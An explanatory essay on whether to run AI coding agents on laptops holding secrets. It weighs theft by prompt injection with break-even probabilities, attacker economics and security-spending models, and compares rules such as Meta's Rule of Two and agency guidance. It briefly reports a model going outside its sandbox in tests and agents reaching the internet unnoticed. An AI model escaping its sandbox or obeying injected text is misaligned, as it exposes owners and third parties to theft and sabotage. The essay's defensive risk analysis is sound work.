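After the first year, running the agent on the laptop is worth $2,640 a year more to the freelance developer than running it on a rented server. A theft from the laptop could cost up to $376,700. The gain comes every year but the theft may never happen, so comparing them requires an estimate of how likely the theft is.

### The break-even probability

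Let *B* be the yearly gain from an arrangement over the next safest one that can do the same work. Let *L* be the loss if someone steals the secrets, and *P* the chance of theft that the arrangement adds in a year. The expected loss is *P* × *L*, which is what thefts would cost per year on average over a very long time. Running the agent pays if

*B* > *P* × *L*

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the break-even probability, *B* / *L*, at which the expected loss equals the gain. For the freelance developer, this is $2,640 / $376,700, or 0.7% a year, equivalent to about one theft every 143 years. Nobody can estimate *P* precisely, but the developer only has to judge whether it is above or below 0.7%.

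Not every theft would cost as much as the high estimate of $376,700, so *L* should be an average over the ways a theft could turn out. If one theft in four cost that much and the rest cost $2,200, as in the low case, *L* would be about $95,800 and the break-even probability would be 2.8%. A developer who uses only the high estimate will turn down arrangements that are worth having.

### What makes up the probability

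For theft through prompt injection, *P* depends on four things: how many texts by strangers the agent reads in a year (*n*), the chance that each one carries an attack (*a*), the chance that the attack works on the agent (*s*), and the chance that containment then fails and the secret gets out (*c*). When the result is small, *P* is roughly

*n* × *a* × *s* × *c*

The exact version is the repeated-tries formula with *a* × *s* × *c* as the chance per try. Theft that needs no injection, such as theft through a poisoned extension, has to be added separately.

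An owner can count *n* from the agent's logs, but the other three are much less certain. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that tracks how much an agent does during a task and intervenes when this is far more than normal for similar tasks. On a benchmark where an automated attacker writes the injections, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. On three other benchmarks, the rate with the same defence was at most 1.4%. An owner who takes *s* from a published test could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten because of the choice of test alone.

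The containment factor is close to 1 if the agent can read the secret and contact any address. A good sandbox lowers it. If there is a 5% chance that this year's sandbox has an exploitable flaw, *P* can't exceed 5% however many attacks arrive.

It is better to use a best guess for each factor than a pessimistic value, and then to see how much the result changes when one factor changes. Pessimistic values for every factor make *P* far too high, because the errors multiply. If all four values are three times too high, *P* is 81 times too high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about the same effect when people combine upper limits on several probabilities.

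### A hobbyist and a maintainer

All figures in these two cases are assumptions. A hobbyist has no spare machine and would save two hours a week by running an agent on the laptop. At $50 an hour for 48 weeks, *B* is $4,800. The laptop holds a few API keys with low spending limits and nothing that belongs to anyone else, so a theft would cost $2,000, mostly in time. The hobbyist would break even at $4,800 / $2,000 = 2.4 thefts a year. Even with one theft every year, the hobbyist would come out $2,800 ahead annually.

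The other person maintains a widely used package and keeps its publishing token on the laptop. The agent saves two hours a week at $100 an hour, so *B* is $9,600. A poisoned release would do $5 million of harm, equivalent to about 2,270 installations at the $2,200 each assumed for the freelance developer's package. The break-even probability is $9,600 / $5,000,000 = 0.19% a year, or one theft in about 520 years.

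Suppose the maintainer's agent is like the one in the earlier GitHub example, which reads 5,000 public issues and comments a year and obeys 2% of attacks. At that example's higher attack rate, 0.003% of the texts contain an attack. If containment fails half the time, *P* is 5,000 × 0.00003 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.15%, and the expected loss is $7,500. On these figures, the maintainer should run the agent, because it would bring an expected profit of $2,100 a year.

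### Which inputs change the answer

The hobbyist's answer is hard to change. Even if one theft a year were certain, the agent would still be worth running if it saved more than 50 minutes a week. With a 1% chance of theft, *L* would have to exceed $480,000 to make the agent not worth running. A loss that large would most likely come from a single credential that doesn't belong on a hobby machine, such as a login to an employer's network.

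The maintainer's answer could easily change:

| Input | Assumed value | Running stops paying | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain | $9,600 | Below $7,500 | $2,400 to $24,000 |
| Loss from a theft | $5 million | Above $6.4 million | $100,000 to $20 million |
| Texts read per year | 5,000 | Above 6,400 | 1,000 to 20,000 |
| Share that carry an attack | 0.003% | Above 0.0038% | 0.00003% to 0.03% |
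| Chance that an attack works | 2% | Above 2.6% | 0.4% to 60% |
| Chance that containment fails | 50% | Above 64% | 5% to 100% |

Because the inputs multiply, raising any of the last five by 28% has the same effect. But the inputs differ in how uncertain they are. The gain could be wrong by a factor of four, while the share of texts that carry an attack could be anywhere in a thousandfold range. Across that range alone, the expected loss runs from $75 to $75,000 a year, so the $2,100 profit means very little.

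These figures also assume that nobody is targeting this maintainer specifically. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of an attacker who gets 100 tries led to a 13% chance of hijacking. If containment fails half the time, the chance of theft is 6.3% and the expected loss is about $317,000. Even without any random attacks, the chance of such an attacker appearing would have to be below about 0.6% a year for the agent's gain to exceed the expected loss. Few people who maintain a widely used package could be confident that their risk is that low.

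The maintainer has more control over *L* than over *P*. If moving the publishing token off the laptop reduces the loss to $50,000, the break-even probability rises from 0.19% to 19%, and running the agent is worthwhile even at a 6.3% chance of theft. This assumes that the maintainer reviews the agent's changes before publishing them. Dividing *P* by a hundred would lower the expected loss just as much, but the maintainer can't check how many attackers there are, while it is possible to check that the token is no longer on the laptop.

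A better model doesn't always improve the balance. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. More capable AI is more productive, but in the model the firm also gives it more access, so a break-in does more damage. If potential losses are high, the firm's best level of deployment can fall as the AI improves, and if they are high enough, the best level is zero. The best level doesn't fall if the firm keeps access the same when it upgrades. Likewise, a developer who switches to a better model and then gives it access to the cloud account raises both *B* and *L*.

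### Harm to other people

The freelance developer would bear only about $33,000 of the $376,700 loss. If they counted only that share, their break-even probability would be 8%, eleven times the 0.7% for the whole loss. The difference is far greater for the maintainer. If a poisoned release took them a week to clean up, worth $4,000, their private break-even point would be 2.4 thefts a year, the same as the hobbyist's. Ignoring other people's losses therefore makes the maintainer's more dangerous case look as safe as the hobbyist's harmless one.

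The US government's Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that companies may rationally spend too little on security because some of the harm falls on others. In Choi's numerical illustration, the best level of AI deployment for a financial firm is 1.84 on the model's scale if the firm counts only its own losses. If the harm to outsiders is as large as the firm's own loss, a regulator who counts both would set the level at 0.26. For health care, where the harm to outsiders is even greater, the regulator would set it at zero. These figures come from chosen parameters and don't describe real firms, but they show how much the best level of deployment can depend on whose losses are counted.

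In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) applies a similar test to software that a model writes and nobody reviews. He is happy with this approach for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner, but calls it "grossly irresponsible" for software that handles other people's information.

Other people also gain from the agent because bugs get fixed sooner, and those gains belong in *B*. If faster repairs saved the package's users $20,000 a year, the break-even probability would rise to 0.59%. But the users never agreed to the risk, and most of them don't know that the maintainer runs an agent. A maintainer whose decision depends on benefits to users should at least tell them how releases are made.

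### Losses too large to average

On the assumed figures, theft costs the maintainer nothing in almost every year and $5 million in about one year in 667, which averages $7,500 a year. Averages work well for someone who faces a risk many times and can pay for the bad years out of the good ones. A person with one laptop isn't in that position, though a company with a thousand developers may come close, as long as one poisoned package doesn't reach all their machines at once.

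*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) compares two investments. One is equally likely to gain $200,000 or lose $100,000, and the other is equally likely to gain $40,000 or $60,000. Both gain $50,000 on average, so a risk-neutral investor, who cares only about averages, is indifferent between them. Most people would prefer the second. Gordon and Loeb assume risk neutrality in their model but exclude catastrophic losses, because they think the assumption becomes unrealistic for them.

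Economists often describe caution with the logarithm of a person's wealth. Falling from $40,000 to $20,000 is then as bad as falling from $20,000 to $10,000. Suppose the freelance developer has $40,000 in savings and counts only the $33,000 that they would lose themselves. After a good year they have $42,640, and after a theft $9,640. The break-even probability solves

(1 − *P*) ln 42,640 + *P* ln 9,640 = ln 40,000

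which gives 4.3%, about half of the 8% that the simple formula gives. As the loss approaches everything the developer owns, the break-even probability falls towards zero, and no yearly saving of a few thousand dollars can justify the risk.

### The risk the laptop already carries

A developer might object that the laptop was never safe, because it already runs hundreds of packages written by strangers. The malware in the Nx and TanStack thefts didn't need an agent to get in. If theft through packages is already likely, the developer might see little reason to worry about slightly more risk.

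The objection is correct about how to calculate. *P* is the risk the agent adds, and Choi's model also leaves out the risk a firm would face without AI. If packages already carry a 2% yearly chance of theft and the agent adds 0.15%, the maintainer should compare 0.15% with the break-even probability, because the total of 2.15% includes the risk of theft without the agent.

But the agent's share of the risk can be larger than it looks. A malicious bug report can't steal a key from a developer who reads it, so prompt injection is a new route of attack. An agent may also install packages that the developer would never have chosen. Even without any prompt injection, if the agent doubled the number of risky installations, it would add about two percentage points to the risk, which is ten times the maintainer's break-even probability.

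If the developer moves all work on the project to a rented server, the packages run there too, and the laptop loses most of its existing risk. Compared with using the server, staying on the laptop would then add 2.15%, not 0.15%.

A developer can also make the same argument for each new tool. Ten tools that each add 0.15% add 1.5% together, though each looked negligible when the developer installed it. Du and colleagues make this point about the actions within a single task. An agent may have permission to restart a service, but if an injection makes it do so repeatedly, the service stays down even though every restart was allowed. A developer could set a limit on the total yearly risk and check each new tool against what is left.

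A high existing risk is also a problem in itself. With a 2% annual risk, the maintainer who could lose $5 million has an expected loss of $100,000 a year before running any agent. Moving the publishing token would reduce that loss too, so most of the benefit of moving it is unrelated to AI.

### Attackers who choose when to strike

Multiplying four averages works for accidents such as storm damage, because storms are no more likely when a roof is weak. It can fail for attacks, because attackers wait until a target is weak. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that formulas of this kind can fail to direct money to where it would most reduce the risk from terrorists.

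Suppose a sandbox has a published but unrepaired flaw for five weeks out of fifty, and ten attacks arrive over the fifty weeks. If the attacks arrive at random, on average one will come during those five weeks. If the attackers wait for flaws to become public, all ten will, and the formula will underestimate the risk by a factor of ten even though every average in it is correct.

Past frequency has the same weakness. A count of malicious skills on ClawHub taken just before the one large campaign there would have missed nearly all of them. The number of attacks last year partly reflects what attackers could gain then, and that gain changes as more agents get access to valuable accounts.

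*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) models an attacker who chooses the number of tries that maximises expected profit. Each try costs the attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, and a success is worth *G*. If *s* is below 1 − e^(−*c*/*G*), which is close to *c*/*G* when *c* is small relative to *G*, even the first try loses money on average, so a rational attacker doesn't start.

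Here *s* is the chance that one try gets past both the model and the sandbox. If each try costs $10, the model gives these results:

| Value to the attacker | Chance per try | Best number of tries | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1% | About 460 | 99% |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | About 2,300 | 90% |
| $100,000 | 0.01% | Practically none | Close to zero |
| $1,000 | 1% | Practically none | Close to zero |

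Making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed barely helps at first, because the attacker tries more often. A second tenfold reduction makes the attack unprofitable and stops it almost completely. A defence that leaves the attack profitable therefore does little against someone who has already chosen the target. Cutting the attacker's potential gain from $100,000 to $1,000 works as well as making each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed.

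Real attackers don't know *s*, and some care about things other than money. The results also depend on tries being independent, which is only roughly true. But the table shows why the maintainer and the hobbyist shouldn't use the same *P*, even with the same agent and sandbox.

### What 300 quiet sessions show

Many people judge the risk from their own experience. Someone who has run an agent for 300 sessions without a theft concludes that it is safe.

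If the chance of theft is *p* per session, the chance of no theft in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that gives at least a 5% chance of no theft is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/*n* rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. After 300 sessions without a theft, the 95% upper limit on *p* is 3/300, or 1% per session. At that rate, a developer who runs 250 sessions a year has a 92% chance of at least one theft in the next year.

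The rate is probably much lower than 1%, but 300 sessions are too few to establish that. The maintainer's break-even probability of 0.19% a year equals about one theft in 130,000 sessions. To lower the upper limit to that rate from experience alone, the maintainer would need about 390,000 sessions without a theft, which would take 1,560 years.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn against using the upper limit in a decision as if it were the best estimate. They recommend starting with an estimate based on other evidence and updating it with the new data. In their medical example, none of 167 patients had reacted badly to a new drug, so the rule gave an upper limit of 1.8%. Combining the same data with the older drug's known rate of 0.15% gave a best estimate of 0.022%.

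The same method shows that a clean record adds little. Suppose the developer starts with an estimate of one theft in 10,000 sessions and trusts it as much as if they had observed that many sessions. After 300 sessions without a theft, the estimate falls to one in 10,300. Someone who starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely ends up at one in 302 after the same 300 sessions. The first estimate implies 0.02 thefts a year and the second 0.8. Nearly all of the difference comes from what each person believed beforehand, so the tests and incident reports deserve more weight than the developer's own record.

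The rule also assumes that every session has the same chance of theft and that sessions don't affect one another, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. These conditions rarely hold for long with agents, because vendors replace models, projects add packages, and attackers invent new methods. A session that seems safe may also include a theft the owner didn't notice, as happened to most victims of the Nx theft.

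The owner's behaviour changes too. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses Johann Rehberger's essay of the same name. Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" describes how organisations that get away with ignoring safety rules come to treat ignoring them as normal. People have partly blamed it for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger argues that companies relax their oversight of AI because "it worked last time", and mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security.

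By May 2026 Willison had noticed the same thing in himself. He no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for production software, because they kept getting simple jobs right. He wrote that each success he hadn't checked made him more likely to trust a model at the wrong moment.

Experience can justify trusting an agent to avoid faults that are common and easy to see, such as bad code. If an agent broke the tests in one session out of ten, 300 sessions would almost certainly have revealed it. Theft of a key is rare and often invisible, so a good record as a programmer is almost no evidence that the agent won't steal one.

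Normalization of deviance makes a trouble-free record weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the developer kept the network off for 300 sessions without trouble and, encouraged by the result, now leaves it on. Those sessions are evidence about running the agent with the network off, and the developer has no record yet with it on. One way to resist this is to write down the conditions under which the agent may run, and to relax them only for a reason other than the lack of trouble, such as moving a key to where the agent can't reach it.

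### How much to spend on protection

Protection takes money and time, and beyond some point more of it isn't worthwhile. Gordon and Loeb's model is the standard way to find that point. They calculate the expected loss without extra protection by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the resulting loss. The firm then chooses the amount of spending that minimizes the total of the spending and the remaining expected loss. At that amount, one more dollar of protection reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

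In one simple version, the expected loss starts at *E*, and spending *k* dollars halves it. Spending *z* dollars reduces it to *E* / (1 + *z*/*k*). The best amount to spend is √(*kE*) − *k*, and the remaining expected loss is √(*kE*). For the maintainer, *E* is $7,500. If $500 a year halves it, the best amount to spend is about $1,440, and the remaining expected loss is about $1,940. The maintainer's yearly profit from the agent rises from $2,100 to about $6,200. If halving the loss cost $7,500 or more, the best amount would be zero.

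In this version the best amount to spend is never more than a quarter of *E*. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of such curves, the best amount never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. For the maintainer, that limit is about $2,760 a year. They also showed that spending on the most exposed information isn't always best, because it can be too expensive to protect. The reduction in expected loss per dollar matters more than how exposed something is. An agent that controls the whole desktop may be an example, because keeping valuable keys away from it is probably cheaper than making it resist injection.

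*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the result to AI agents. It recommends spending no more than about a third of the expected harm on controls such as human review, and warns against elaborate review of actions that could do little damage.

The 37% limit depends on assumptions that often fail for a single laptop:

- The owner is risk-neutral. A more cautious one should spend more.
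- There are no fixed costs. A monitoring service at $3,600 a year exceeds the maintainer's limit, but it would still be better than nothing if it removed more than 48% of the expected loss.
- Spending affects only the chance that an attack succeeds, and the chance of an attack stays fixed. Ebel and Mitra found that when attackers respond to the defence, the best spending is generally well above Gordon and Loeb's figure.
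- Everything happens in a single period with constant risks. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that come in waves.
- Each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and no amount of money removes the risk completely.

In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) tested whether 37% of the expected loss is a universal limit on justified spending, which Gordon and Loeb had left open. He constructed cases that meet all their conditions but justify spending up to 50%. If one technical condition is relaxed, the figure can approach 100%. He built these cases from threats that a fixed sum can remove entirely. Later work, cited by Ebel and Mitra, proved that the 37% limit holds whenever each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the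 one before.

Taking a key off the machine is closer to Willemson's cases, because it does little good until it is finished and then removes nearly all of the risk to that key. If the only way to protect the maintainer's token cost $6,000 a year and removed the whole $7,500 expected loss, it would be worth buying, even though the price is 80% of that loss.

Harm to others also raises the limit on security spending. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) showed that counting this harm increases the best amount to spend by at most 37% of the expected harm. With a 1% yearly chance of theft, the freelance developer's own expected loss is $330, which justifies spending up to about $120 a year. Including other people's expected loss of about $3,440 raises the limit to nearly $1,400.

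Any such budget is only as accurate as the estimate of the expected loss. The maintainer's expected loss could be anywhere from $75 to $75,000 a year, so the 37% limit could be anywhere from $28 to $27,600. The first purchase is much easier to choose than the total budget. Moving the publishing token might take four hours, or $400 of the maintainer's time, and it would pay for itself within a year unless the true expected loss is near the bottom of that range.

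## When to refuse whatever the gain

The maintainer's expected loss is so uncertain that it is tempting to skip the calculation and follow a rule. Security agencies and companies have proposed several rules that need no probability. Their answers differ most clearly in three cases:

- A hobbyist's agent works on the hobbyist's own project, on a laptop with a few API keys that have low spending limits.
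- An employee's agent works on a company's private code and can upload changes to it.
- An administrator's agent runs on a machine that holds production keys, which open the live systems that the company's customers use.

All three agents also read public documentation and install packages.

### What the owner could tolerate

David C of the NCSC argues that some risk of prompt injection will always remain. If a system's security can't tolerate that risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs." He tells designers to judge the possible damage by assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For an agent with shell access, that means assuming the attacker can run any command the user can.

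The hobbyist would lose about $2,000, which is annoying but bearable. Whether the company could bear its loss depends on its code. Grafana Labs lost all of its repositories and carried on, but a company that relies on one secret algorithm might not. A stranger with the administrator's access could shut down or alter the live systems, and few companies could tolerate that.

This test sets no threshold for "tolerate", so a company that wants an agent badly enough can call almost any risk tolerable. A strict version would assume one theft every year and allow the agent only if its gain exceeded the whole loss. The hobbyist would pass, with a gain of $4,800 against a loss of $2,000. The package maintainer would fail even after moving the publishing token, with a gain of $9,600 against a loss of $50,000. David C doesn't go that far. He also wants to make attacks less likely, which would be pointless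 if only the worst case mattered.

He is cautious partly because of what happened with SQL injection. These attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches before safer defaults became normal, and he fears AI products will repeat this.

In May 2026 the NCSC also advised that an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Few owners could fully meet that standard, since even OpenAI took eleven days to notice that its agents had reached the internet.

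The NCSC's interim guidance from August is easier to apply. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) explains that organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, and shouldn't rely on the model's built-in safety features. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that they should be able to shut the agent down quickly in an emergency. A shutdown helps if someone is watching, but it won't restore a database the agent has already deleted.

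### Rights that drop to those of the text's author

David C also recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. For example, an agent that reads emails from strangers should have no tool that its owner wouldn't give to a stranger.

This rule would have prevented the setup behind the Cline incident. The GitHub users who filed bug reports weren't allowed to run commands on Cline's build system, so the agent that read their reports shouldn't have been allowed to either.

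For coding agents in general, the rule is extremely strict. It depends on who wrote the text an agent reads, regardless of how damaging a theft would be. Once the hobbyist's agent opened a stranger's README, it would have to stop running commands on the laptop, even though the hobbyist has little to lose. The employee's agent could keep editing private code after reading text from colleagues who can also edit that code, but not after reading a public web page. The administrator's agent could read only what other administrators had written.

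It is also hard to enforce because files and repositories often combine work by different authors. A colleague's file may contain an error message copied from a forum, and a company's repository usually includes packages written by hundreds of outsiders.

The rule becomes practical if the agent runs on a machine the owner would lend to a stranger, because the agent then has no permissions that the owner would need to revoke. A rented server with a copy of a public project meets this condition, but one with a company's private code doesn't.

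### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits the combination of things an agent can do in one session. Meta lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these three properties until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The rule is partly based on Willison's lethal trifecta, but C includes deleting files and altering a live system, not only sending data out, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft.

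The hobbyist's agent has properties A and C. It has B only if the API keys count as sensitive, and moving them to a credential proxy would remove B. The employee's agent has all three properties as long as it can read the web, so the company has to remove one of them or supervise the agent.

Meta describes a hypothetical internal coding agent that gives up A, the ability to process untrusted input. The agent can change some production systems without a person approving each step, but a filter checks who wrote each piece of data before the agent sees it. People review anything the filter wrongly blocks.

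An agent can also give up a property partway through a session. Meta describes an agent that first uses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses its connection before it opens internal systems. The employee's agent could look up the documentation first, then work on the private code offline. Any injection from the web would still be in its context, but the agent couldn't send the code anywhere. It could still write a back door into the code, so someone would have to review the changes before uploading them.

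An administrator's agent with production keys would satisfy the Rule of Two if it read only trusted text, much like Meta's internal coder. This makes sense if prompt injection is the only danger, but Mythos 5 often went outside its sandbox in Anthropic's tests without any injected text. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that least privilege is still necessary.

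Human supervision is also a weak reason to make an exception. Meta cautions that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

### The six agencies' limit

Six national agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States take the strictest official position. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Australian Signals Directorate publishes the full text, which NCSC New Zealand dates to 1 May 2026.

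This guidance allows the hobbyist's task, but shell access with all of the user's rights is broad access, so the agent should have its own account or a container. The guidance clearly rules out the administrator's agent. It also rules out the employee's agent if the company considers its private code sensitive, as most companies do. Taken literally, the agencies' guidance advises against much of what professional programmers use agents for.

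The limit is probably best read as a starting point for organisations with little experience of agents, since other parts of the document don't fit a literal reading. The agencies recommend beginning with low-risk tasks and expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases. They also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, which an organisation would hardly need if its agents only did low-risk work. The agencies wrote mainly for government, critical infrastructure and industry rather than for hobbyists.

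Their advice about reversibility is more useful for the company's private code. They want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to undo, and the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions those are. The company could let the agent edit freely on a separate branch, where bad edits are easy to undo, but require a person to publish releases, which are hard to undo. This wouldn't prevent theft of the code, which nobody can undo, so the company would still need to limit the agent's network access.

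The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. If the administrator wants an agent to restart a service whenever it fails, a ten-line script could do that without reading text written by other people.

### Organisations that banned agents

In February 2026, the large South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun restricted the use of OpenClaw at work. Kakao's restriction covered its internal network and work devices, and the company told Financial News (2026) that it wanted to protect its "information assets". The Asia Business Daily's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You*, which spells OpenClaw's name as Koreans pronounce it, reports that Microsoft also considered the agent too vulnerable for companies to use. Kim Sunghoon, who heads the AI company Upstage, however, called for both caution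 and as much testing and building as possible.

China followed in March with notices warning government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) adds that some employees couldn't install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, while other notices only required prior approval. The stated reason was security. OpenClaw needs unusually broad access to private data and can communicate externally.

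These restrictions didn't stop OpenClaw from spreading elsewhere. On 11 March, the day of Bloomberg Law's report, people queued at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing to have it installed on their laptops. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 1,000 people lining up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, and local governments offered subsidies to companies that built on it. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* says that use kept growing despite the warnings. The restrictions applied to work devices and networks, so this growth doesn't mean they failed. It is reasonable to have different policies for a state bank's computers and a retiree's laptop. But none of the organisations that imposed the restrictions has published figures on whether its staff obeyed or whether the ban prevented any thefts.

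Goldman Sachs limits Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools to engineers, according to internal guidance updated in October and described in *Who in your business should have an AI coding agent?* (Heaton, 2026). Traders and bankers lost access, but "strats", who work between trading, research and software engineering, kept it. As recently as July, the bank's chief information officer had praised non-technical staff for building tools with AI. Goldman says only that it considers factors including productivity and risk management, and it hasn't linked the decision to any incident.

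A limit like Goldman's, which restricts agents to engineers, probably reduces careless leaks. Heaton, who works for a technology consultancy, points out that people who have never used version control are the most likely to publish a file of passwords they didn't know existed. But engineers usually have more valuable keys, so the limit leaves agents on the machines where a theft would do the most damage.

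### Replacing local agents with remote ones

Some programmers would ban agents from local machines but still let the company use them. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics* argues that people want an agent to be powerful, easy to set up and secure, but can have only two of these. Its author runs Claude Code locally without permission prompts and expects it to delete everything on the computer one day.

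The author recommends turning on Claude Code's sandbox and blocking access to files that hold keys, but calls both measures "bandaids". An agent has to read and write files to be useful, and files on the disk also configure the agent, so the author assumes that nothing on the disk is safe. The author instead proposes running the agent in a cloud microVM that a script rebuilds for every session, while a proxy holds the keys elsewhere. This setup also lets a bug report start an agent automatically, and staff at the author's company produce more than 30% of their pull requests entirely through Slack.

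The author sells such a service. "Inherently unsafe" is too strong for the hobbyist, who would give up a convenient arrangement to avoid losing at most $2,000. The advice is good for the employee, because private code is easy to copy to another machine and the employee's other secrets can stay behind. It works for the administrator only if the production keys don't move too. Even without the keys, a remote agent with unlimited access to live systems through a proxy can do nearly as much damage there as a local one.

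### The case against strict rules

Strict rules limit an agent's usefulness because the access that makes it risky also makes it useful. In a February interview with Fortune (2026) about OpenClaw, Shea-Blymyer called this the fundamental tension in such systems. The employee in the example wants an agent that can look up an error online, fix the private code and upload the result. This is a routine part of the job, but the dropping-rights rule, the Rule of Two and a literal reading of the six agencies' limit would all forbid or interrupt it.

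Employees may also ignore a ban. PagerDuty reports that 66% of 1,250 office professionals had used AI tools at work despite believing their employer didn't permit them. In a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees, described in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*, between a fifth and a third used AI outside their IT department's control. A banned agent on a private laptop has none of the company's sandboxing or monitoring, so a ban that many people ignore could make the company less safe.

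These surveys are weak evidence about coding agents because they cover AI tools in general, and pasting a paragraph into a chatbot is much less dangerous than giving an agent a shell. PagerDuty's also covers only people outside IT and technology roles. Neither survey shows that bans cause people to use unapproved tools. In Lenovo's survey, many employees said their employer provided no AI tools or no training. A company that bans local agents should therefore probably offer a remote one the same day.

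A third objection is that developers already accept similar risks from software packages. A rule consistent with Meta's would forbid most package installations on a machine with valuable keys, because install scripts run code written by strangers. Defenders of strict rules can accept this, but then banning only the agent may achieve little on a machine where developers keep installing packages.

Refusing to use AI also has a security downside. In a speech in March, NCSC head Richard Horne called manually produced software "consistently vulnerable" and described replacing it as a huge opportunity. But in a blog post published at the same time, the NCSC warned that AI-written code currently poses "intolerable risks" for many organisations, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*.

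### Where the rules and the expected-loss method disagree

The new figures in these expected-loss calculations are assumptions. The hobbyist breaks even at 2.4 thefts a year, as before. The employee's agent saves $48,000 a year compared with no agent, and losing the code would cost $500,000, so the break-even probability of theft is 9.6% a year. Doing the administrator's work on another machine would take an extra half hour a week, so running the agent next to the production keys saves only $2,400 a year. If a theft would cost $10 million, the break-even probability is 0.024% a year, or about one theft in 4,200 years.

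| Position | Hobby project | Private code | Production keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk | Run | Run if the company could survive losing the code | Refuse |
| Dropping rights | Run on a machine a stranger could use | Run on colleagues' text only | Run on administrators' text only |
| Rule of Two | Run, with the API keys moved | Run after removing one property, or with supervision | The same |
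| Six agencies | Run with narrow access | Refuse, if taken literally | Refuse |
| Remote agents only | Move the agent | Move the agent | Move the agent but not the keys |
| Expected loss | Run | Run if the chance of theft is below 9.6% | Refuse unless the chance is below 0.024% |

The methods mostly lead to the same decision for the hobbyist. The same is true for the administrator, except under the two rules that deal mainly with injected text. The decisions differ most for private code, where most professional use takes place.

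The expected-loss method and the six agencies' advice can also lead to different decisions in an emergency. Suppose an outage costs the administrator's company $200,000 an hour, and an agent on the production machine could end it an hour sooner. The break-even probability for that one session is 2%. The true risk is probably lower, so the expected-loss method favours running the agent, while the six agencies would still refuse. The administrator might get most of the gain without the risk by having a chat model suggest commands, then checking and running them.

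The Rule of Two can be too lenient, because it lets the administrator's agent run as long as it reads only trusted text. If such an agent has even a 0.1% chance per year of destroying live data by mistake, and this would also cost $10 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year against a gain of $2,400.

One advantage of rules is that owners can check whether they are following them. An administrator can find out who can write to the files that an agent reads, but not how many public texts contain an attack. Someone who wants to use the agent can pick a low estimate of that number to justify it. A company with thousands of employees also can't expect each of them to estimate probabilities, but it could use the expected-loss method once to choose a rule for each type of machine, and have employees follow it.

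The calculation also leads a cautious owner to refuse when a theft could take nearly everything they have. If customers would bear most of the loss, the owner's willingness to gamble isn't a good enough reason to run the agent.

### Choosing, and when to choose again

These conditions combine the rules with the expected-loss method. They are judgements, and an owner with good evidence about a particular machine could reasonably depart from them.

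| Choice | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent as it is | Everything within reach belongs to the owner, including what the logged-in browser opens, and the yearly gain exceeds the worst loss | The hobbyist |
| Run it with the secrets removed | The task needs this machine, the valuable keys can move, and a person reviews changes before they go live | A developer whose test device plugs into the laptop |
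| Run it on another machine | A copy of the project is enough, the agent gets only narrow credentials that expire, and no open connection leads back to the laptop | The employee with private code |
| Don't run it | Keys that could ruin the owner or seriously harm others must stay within reach, or a script or chat model would do nearly as well | The administrator, unless the keys can move |

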